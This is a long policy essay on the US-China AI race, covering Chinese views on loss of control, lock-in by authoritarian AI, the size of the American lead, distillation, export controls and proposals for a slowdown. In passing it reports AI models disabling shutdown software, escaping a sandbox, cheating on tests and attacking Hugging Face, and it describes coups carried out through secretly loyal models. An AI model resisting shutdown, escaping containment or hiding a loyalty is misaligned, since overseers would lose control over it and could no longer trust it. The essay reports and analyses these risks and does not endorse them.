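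Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since at least September 2024, when a safety framework issued under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes what followed. A longer version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

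China does not yet have a general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that the government was speeding up its research into one. Such a law would be much better evidence of China's intentions than speeches have been, because it would show whether the government will restrict the most capable models or mainly regulate content and use.

Xi has made human control a regular theme. In July 2026, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must be safe and controllable, and compared it to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, explained that development needs speed but rests on steadiness. At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)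 contrasts this with Trump's statement the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a call for healthier competition. Xi did not propose to end the competition, and neither government agreed to slow down.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival.

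Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs, who reports Sheehan's reading, cautions that others may see the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. But the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article eleven days later, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

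The warning takes up a single sentence of the essay, after longer passages on faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommends better monitoring, red lines, and room for industry to experiment, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and build trust from there. He also blames "individual countries" for eroding trust between the great powers through export controls and exclusive clubs, a description that plainly fits the United States.

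Other parts of the Chinese state mean something different by control. Lee argues that Americans mostly debate safety against speed, whereas in China the main tension is between speed and the party's command of information and social order. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk that began with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Lee therefore asks whose control Xi means when he speaks of human control.

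A party that insists on controlling everything has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls, but its usual tools may not work. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Those measures could stop a system that someone noticed in time, but they would do little against one that had copied itself abroad or that behaved well until it was too late to stop.

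### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies publish little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count gives a minor variant as much weight as a flagship. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but outsiders can't check tests that a company doesn't publish.

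Lee attributes part of the silence to the pressures on these companies. A developer that breaks rules on politically sensitive content can put its future business at risk, so it worries about those rules before it worries about distant catastrophes. The state's own testing has a similar emphasis. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes an official effort to measure faults such as data leaks and false answers. Some people in China do work on the larger dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier risks. But Lee thinks this community has far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies.

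Results from individual models are mixed. A Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things, and the worst cheating in Gray Swan's tests was by American models.

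Some Chinese executives think the most serious risks have not reached them yet. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American companies discuss, and suggested that the country's developers might need to speed up. Chorzempa says Chinese companies expect American ones to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to build on the results.

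A company's behaviour as a follower is a poor guide to how it would act in the lead, because a leader has nobody ahead of it to solve problems first. A Chinese company in the lead might meet the dangers directly and become more careful, but it might also find that it had never trained the specialists it now needed. If Chorzempa is right, m_r also depends partly on American choices, since American companies make their rivals' AI safer too when they publish safety methods that work. For now, the evidence supports a higher m_r for the main Chinese companies than for the most careful American ones, but not the assumption that every American company would be safer than every Chinese one.

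### Why neither side believes the other

A government can endorse human control without giving anything up. Its statements are more credible when they require it to give something up or bind people it governs. Xi's remarks at the White House are weak evidence because he was addressing a foreign government and promised nothing specific. The guidelines on agents are stronger evidence because Chinese developers have to comply with them. The *Qiushi* essay falls in between. It binds nobody, but the party's own officials read the journal, so the essay is not aimed only at foreigners.

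Other evidence points the other way. A Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments in September to be cautious about military AI, but Lee finds little sign in the People's Liberation Army's published doctrine that anyone there favours restraint. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal to slow down as fearmongering. Warnings about AI can also serve a political purpose. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the *Qiushi* website that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk, then presented the attack as proof that American policy neglects safety.

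American warnings look just as convenient to some Chinese commentators. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collects their views for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks American companies have become nervous as Chinese models have improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma says. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, argues that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), argues more cautiously that rules on AI should not become a way to lock in the advantages some countries already have.

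A state newspaper has an interest in this interpretation, but it has some basis. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China, and he also wants tighter controls on chips. Both someone who sincerely feared misaligned AI and someone who mainly wanted to stay ahead might propose that. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have both said openly that the United States must not lose its lead. The distrust also goes beyond official commentary. Liu believes the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

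China's proposals suit China equally well. Qing Yuan wants an end to unilateral export controls and more sharing of open technology, both of which would help a follower catch up. Both sides' warnings could still be true, but because they are also self-interested, further warnings will persuade nobody. Each government has to look for evidence in the other's actions.

### How an authoritarian lead could become permanent

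If an authoritarian government built powerful AI and kept it under control, the fear is that its rule would never end. The more someone expects the government to cause a catastrophe through carelessness instead, the less they should worry about permanent rule. Amodei distinguishes the two outcomes and argues that Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

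*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the main case that such rule could last. The argument has four steps.

1. Rulers need other people's consent. However brutal a government is, soldiers have to fire when it tells them to and officials have to carry out its orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.
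2. AI could do the work of those people. If machines do the fighting, watching and administering, and are aligned with the ruler, the ruler no longer needs a large number of willing subordinates. Workers lose their power too, since a strike achieves little when machines run the economy.
3. The regime could stop its aims from drifting. Computers can copy information exactly, correct errors in it and store it in many places. An AI that interprets the regime's founding aims doesn't grow old, and its keepers can compare every later version with the original.
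4. Nobody outside could overthrow it. The regime would need overwhelming power over other states, or an agreement with them that no one could break.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that institutions run by AI could competently pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue only that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will attempt it. The table applies their reasoning to the usual ways regimes fall.

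| How regimes fall | What AI could change | What the regime would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and a successor changes course | AI goes on applying the old aims | Confidence that the AI interprets them correctly |
| Generals or officials stage a coup | Fewer people hold posts that matter | Engineers who don't take secret control of the AI |
| Crowds protest and soldiers refuse to shoot | Machines obey, and surveillance finds organisers early | Obedience in situations that nobody has tested |
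| Strikes or shortages bring down the economy | Machines do the work | Secure supplies of chips and electricity |
| Another state defeats or outperforms the regime | A decisive advantage removes outside rivals | An advantage that lasts |

The right-hand column shows how much has to go well for the regime. Its AI must be aligned to a higher standard than anyone can achieve today. The regime must also survive the transition, when the soldiers and officials it plans to replace still have their weapons and posts, and strong reasons to object.

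The last step is the hardest, because a country can lead in AI without coming close to ruling the world. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Without that advantage, the more likely result is a government that its own people can't remove but that still has to live with other states. That would be a disaster for its people, but it wouldn't settle everyone else's future.

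The AI+ plans show no sign that China's leaders intend to rule the world permanently. But Chen Yixin's priorities suggest that they would welcome AI that made unrest at home easier to prevent, so the early steps that the argument describes could happen without such an intention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts autocracies strengthened by AI among the challenges that people can't always leave to future AI systems, and recommends preparing for them now.

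### Permanent oppression compared with extinction

Most people living under authoritarian governments today would much rather live than die, which is a good first reason to rank even a long dictatorship above extinction. A regime with aligned superintelligence might also make its subjects healthy and rich, though that will be less reassuring to people who care more about freedom than material welfare.

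Regimes may also soften. Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao Zedong died in 1976. But both changes followed a ruler's death, which is one of the routes to change that AI would close off, according to the lock-in argument. Taiwan better supports the optimistic view, because Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law there in 1987 while he was still in power, though under pressure.

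The strength of this hope depends on how close to perfect the lock-in is. If a regime has a 1% chance of softening in each century, it has a 63% chance of softening within 10,000 years. If AI reduces the chance per century to 0.01%, the chance within 10,000 years is only 1%, but within a million years it is again 63%. Extinction leaves no such chance, so for someone who thinks in millions of years, a locked-in regime is nearly as bad as extinction only if the lock-in is nearly perfect. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could be, so that person has to take the paper seriously.

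Some oppressive futures could be worse than extinction. A ruler might use advanced technology to keep enemies alive and punish them forever. Or a regime might create vast numbers of digital people, give them no rights, and force them to work in misery. Karnofsky made an exception in his ranking for cases like these.

A small chance of such a future can outweigh everything else in v. If a rival's aligned future would probably be worth 0.7, but has a one in twenty chance of being as bad as −10, the average is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.165. Two people can agree about what Chinese leadership would normally be like and still disagree strongly about v, because one gives more weight to the cruellest possibility. But that possibility counts in favour of racing only if it is more likely under the rival than under one's own side.

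### Is one's own side safe?

The simple model gives an aligned future under the actor's own lead a value of 1, as though a democracy that won would remain one. But the lock-in argument applies to democracies too. An American president also depends on soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders and officials who can resign or talk to the press, and courts need people who respect their rulings. If machines take over those jobs, a democracy loses some of the same protection.

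In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could help a small group seize power, including in an established democracy.

The most straightforward route to a coup is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the person at the top. For example, if military robots obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal, the head of state does not have to persuade any officers to join.

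Secret loyalty is harder to detect. An executive or a few engineers could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the model could pass this loyalty on to later systems, including ones that governments and armies eventually deploy.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A company's leaders might have internal models far ahead of anything the public can use, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match. A government that controlled the leading project could have the same advantage. Liu also fears a version of this future, in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else has only weak AI.

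Davidson and his co-authors recommend safeguards for each route. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Several independent bodies should have access to the most powerful systems, and armies should avoid relying on any one developer. Democracies are better placed than China to adopt these measures because they have opposition parties, independent courts and competing companies. This is a reason to prefer a democratic lead, but only if the safeguards are in place before machines replace the people who now provide them.

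The work shows how a seizure of power could happen, but not how likely it is. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the defenders of a constitution would have AI as well. A hidden loyalty would also have to go undetected in every test, and developers already struggle to make models do what they want even when they aren't hiding it.

The simple model shows roughly how likely a seizure of power at home would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a seizure would produce a future worth 0.5, the same as the rival's aligned future in the base case. If the risk of a seizure is the same whether the actor races or slows down, it has to reach 75% before slowing is as good as racing. If only racing carries the risk, 19% is enough.

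The second assumption is an exaggeration, but haste tends to make exclusive access and secret loyalties more likely. A government in a hurry may concentrate the work in one secret project, let fewer people inspect it, and automate the army before anyone has settled whose orders the machines should refuse. Caution can also concentrate power. A slowdown that closed every laboratory except one licensed project would leave that project's leaders with no competitors and more time to use their advantage.

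## How large is the lead, and does being first decide anything?

In the competition frame, being first matters a great deal. How much it actually matters depends on how far ahead the leader is and what the leader can do before others catch up. Bauschard points out that "Who leads in AI?" is many questions. Different countries could have the best model, the most computing power, the widest use of AI in industry, the strongest factories and the most effective military systems.

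### The best models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of tests into an index. On that index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. CAISI then checks how long ago American models reached the same ability as a Chinese model. In April 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5, the newest American model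 CAISI tested, would succeed more than nine times in ten.

In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which came closer to American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with an American model released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity with one released four months earlier. Import AI (2026) reports that AISI also found the cybersecurity gap shrinking.

Other measures suggest that the gap has almost gone. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence, which later put it at about 3%. Fortune (2026) explains that Stanford tracks scores from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage lead means little. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people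 would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 56% of the time.

| Measure | Period | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, two Chinese models in cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
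| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only two months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train a model for public tests, even by accident, but not for tests they have never seen.

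The date of the comparison also matters, because the gap shrinks whenever a Chinese company releases a new flagship model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. One general ranking put only two newer American models ahead of Kimi K3.

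A week later, however, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, the best American models managed to run code of their own choosing on the target in 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

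Judging by the more careful tests, the lead was roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. It was smaller for short answers and larger for long tasks that a model carries out alone. All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Companies also have stronger internal models, and the lead in those is harder to measure but matters more, because a decisive advantage would probably come from one of them.

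### Computing power, factories and armies

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

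The United States' sevenfold advantage over China in computing power has produced a lead of only months in the best models. Chinese developers make up part of the difference through efficient engineering and copying. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so even with equally good models, the United States could put several times as many AI agents to work on research.

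China, however, leads in industrial robots, patents and publications, according to Fortune. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing models openly and putting AI to use quickly throughout the economy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Neither side publishes enough to show who is ahead in military use, and chatbot rankings are a poor measure of it.

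### From a small lead to a decisive one

Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine in which a small lead ends in control of the world. Four things have to happen for that to occur: AI automates AI research, the leader pulls away, its research yields new weapons or cyberattacks, and rivals can't respond.

The automation of research is the step with the most evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly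 seven weeks of full-time work.

This would still not be enough to replace a research laboratory. A model that fails half the time needs supervision, and research includes choosing questions whose answers nobody can check quickly. METR also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but measures it less precisely.

Experts disagree about when an intelligence explosion might begin. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Barnett's co-author Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Even on his estimate, the current lead has a one in five chance of still mattering when an explosion begins. If full automation takes until 2040, the countries could change places many times before then.

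Faster research would widen the leader's advantage in capability even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. If the follower is L months behind and capability doubles every d months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With a lag of seven months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader's models can handle tasks nearly four times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would mean tasks 128 times as long.

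However, the follower would still reach the leader's present level seven months later. The leader would have to use its advantage in that time or lengthen its lead. More chips could help lengthen it by letting the leader run more AI researchers and experiments. But shortages of chips and electricity could slow the leader down, and the easiest discoveries may run out. Amadori and colleagues report a belief that AI would overcome such shortages through better designs, but new chips still need factories, which take time to build.

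Turning research into military power takes time as well. Bauschard objects that a high benchmark score doesn't produce drones. Someone has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment. China's manufacturing strength could partly offset an American lead in design.

This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. The best American models now complete AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts. But the simulated network has no active defenders, and the test imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. Defenders can also use the leader's models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

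The last step is the most doubtful, because rivals have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning would let anyone dominate the losers completely. A leader would need to be nearly certain that it could disable or intercept a retaliatory strike. If a rival launched 600 warheads and the leader's defences stopped 99% of them, six would still get through. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent could also build more missiles, disperse them or, as Bauschard warns, attack while the deterrent still worked.

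Doubts about each step compound quickly. If someone gives the automation of research Erdil's 20% and each of the other three steps an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of decisive advantage is 2.5%. With 80% for every step, it is 41%. All of these inputs except Erdil's 20% are invented, but even 2.5% is too large to ignore when the prize is control of the world. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, such doubts lower the winner's advantage and so weaken the case for racing.

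### What a few months were worth in cryptography

A recent case gives some idea of how valuable a lead can be, even if it isn't decisive. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

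The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

A state that could break a rival's encryption could read the rival's secrets, including old messages it had intercepted and stored. Nobody outside a small group knows how close these findings come to making this possible. The advantage would also fade as the rival moved to replacement systems, which already exist. Every government had a reason to switch quickly once the companies announced that the weaknesses were real.

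The lead's value is easier to judge for defence, because the leader has time to make repairs before others can attack. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. If a rival's models were eight months behind and could make the same discovery when they caught up, they would make it in August 2027, after the switch. If they were four months behind, they would make it in April, possibly before the switch. Organisations that take years to replace their systems would be exposed in either case.

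This calculation assumes that discoveries of this kind depend mainly on how capable the models are. Two companies made theirs independently, which supports the assumption but also means that neither could count on being the only one to know. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warns that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A few months' lead therefore gave a head start on repairs, which is a real benefit but far from control over anyone else. The lead would have mattered much more if no replacement had existed.

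### How haste helps the follower

A head start matters less if rivals can copy the work. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which traces how the practice spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

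SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a think tank that wants to protect the American lead, reports Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

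In the simple model, if followers copy this quickly, racing adds danger without improving the chance of leading. Suppose American companies release a model three months early, and a Chinese company needs six months to match it. The Chinese model also arrives three months early, so the lead is still six months, but both countries have less time for safety work. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) draws the same conclusion and adds that American advances also reach China through open-source models, hiring and theft.

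How far this applies depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't distinguish the effect of distillation from that of the developers' own work. Distillation can't reproduce all of a strong model's abilities, and the researchers in Shanghai warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

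If a company doesn't release a model, outsiders can't distill it. The argument is therefore strongest against rushing products to market, and weaker against a secret project, where a rival would have to steal the model or make the same discoveries itself.

### Lengthening a lead without going faster

A leader can also gain time by making it harder for rivals to catch up. In the simple model, this raises w_s, the chance that an actor still leads after slowing down, without making the leader's own AI more dangerous. The main tools are limits on chip exports, barriers to distillation, and better protection of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model.

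Export controls have limited China's supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

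Despite the controls, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest Malaysia as one possible route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

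Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences for large amounts of such access. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to release a major model every year or more, instead of every six months, if it loses all overseas computing power. Its newest model would then be about six months old on average, instead of three.

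The same report gives the best evidence that barriers to distillation work. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) explains how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism against distillation, which it describes as a widely accepted industry technique.

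*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the combined pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The restrictions have been in place for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to confirm that forecast. Companies under pressure find ways to use less computing power. In November, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches models about three to four times its size. The restrictions also add to China's distrust of the United States.

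A single theft of a model's weights could erase a lead that took months to build. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws. They thought companies could not yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Building defenses that could would take years of work on hardware and on limiting who can access the weights, so a company would have to start before its model is dangerous.

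Chip controls give some protection even after a theft. A thief with a seventh of the computing power could run a stolen model straight away, but it could run far fewer copies and would have less capacity to train a successor. Better security is also useful regardless of China, because criminals and a company's own employees can steal weights too.

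## Can a leader use its lead to be careful?

Some people hope to satisfy both frames by having a careful developer or country get ahead and then use part of its lead for safety. People in the competition frame would get the leader they want, and that leader would have time to take the care that people in the caution frame want. *Racing to the Precipice* gives the idea some theoretical support, because the leader in its model chooses more safety when its lead is larger. But the strategy works only if the leader actually slows down.

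### From the minefield to the race to the top

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky compares developers of transformative AI to people racing across a minefield, where each wants to cross first but one misstep could kill everyone. A careful developer may build misaligned AI itself if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may do so first. Karnofsky suggests that it should work on alignment, share evidence of danger, make deals to avoid racing, and protect discoveries that would help reckless competitors catch up. Provided it is ahead, it could also put its own safe AI to wide use, for example to repair security flaws, so that dangerous systems arriving later would have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

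Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to national strategy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, and wanted the United States to enter that period well ahead of China. He thought a lead of a year or two would let the country "cash in" some of the time on extra alignment work, while a lead of only a month or two would leave no room for mistakes. He therefore stressed security, since a single theft could shrink the lead from years to months.

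Dario Amodei gave figures for a similar plan in a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own AI was safe. He thought export controls were the best way to create such a lead, but acknowledged that the attempt might be futile.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has its own version of the strategy, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that a careful company can change how the rest of the industry behaves. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more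 interested in the practice.

Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

### Why Amodei proposed a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts that position with the one he took in September. In July, Amodei signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" with more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary.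 Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown.

By September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei thought the time had come. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither reason concerns China, so the obstacle he had seen in January was still there, but his estimate of the danger had changed.

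He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
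2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
3. Global coordination. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

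Amodei also sets a limit, which Bauschard calls "the China clause". Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead as well as use it. He proposes tighter export controls, more action against chip smuggling, and better security for models. A policy paper from Anthropic on AI leadership in 2028 similarly argues that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid wasting the advantage in computing power they already have.

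### What a nine-month lead would buy

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both sides have been advancing at the same speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of that speed and the rival carries on as before, the leader loses 1 − s months of its lead every month, so the two are level after L / (1 − s) months. A nine-month lead therefore allows nine months of complete standstill or 18 months at half speed. In both cases, the leader reaches any later level of capability nine months after it otherwise would have. The total delay can't exceed the lead without the leader falling behind, however it spreads the slowdown.

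The rival might not carry on as before, because some of its progress may come from copying the leader. If a share c of it does, and slows down along with the leader, the two are level after

L / [(1 − s)(1 − c)]

months. The table shows the results, including those for a leader that believes it is nine months ahead but has overestimated its lead by half, so that the true figure is six.

| Leader's speed | Lead of nine months | True lead of six months | Lead of nine months, a third of rival's progress copied |
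|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | 9 months | 6 months | 13.5 months |
| Half speed | 18 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 36 months | 24 months | 54 months |

If the leader with the mistaken estimate stops for nine months, it ends up three months behind. Even if it stops for only six, planning to keep three months in reserve, it loses its whole lead. An error of this size is realistic. CAISI found one Chinese model six months behind American ones overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity, so a government that relied on the overall figure would overestimate its cybersecurity lead by half.

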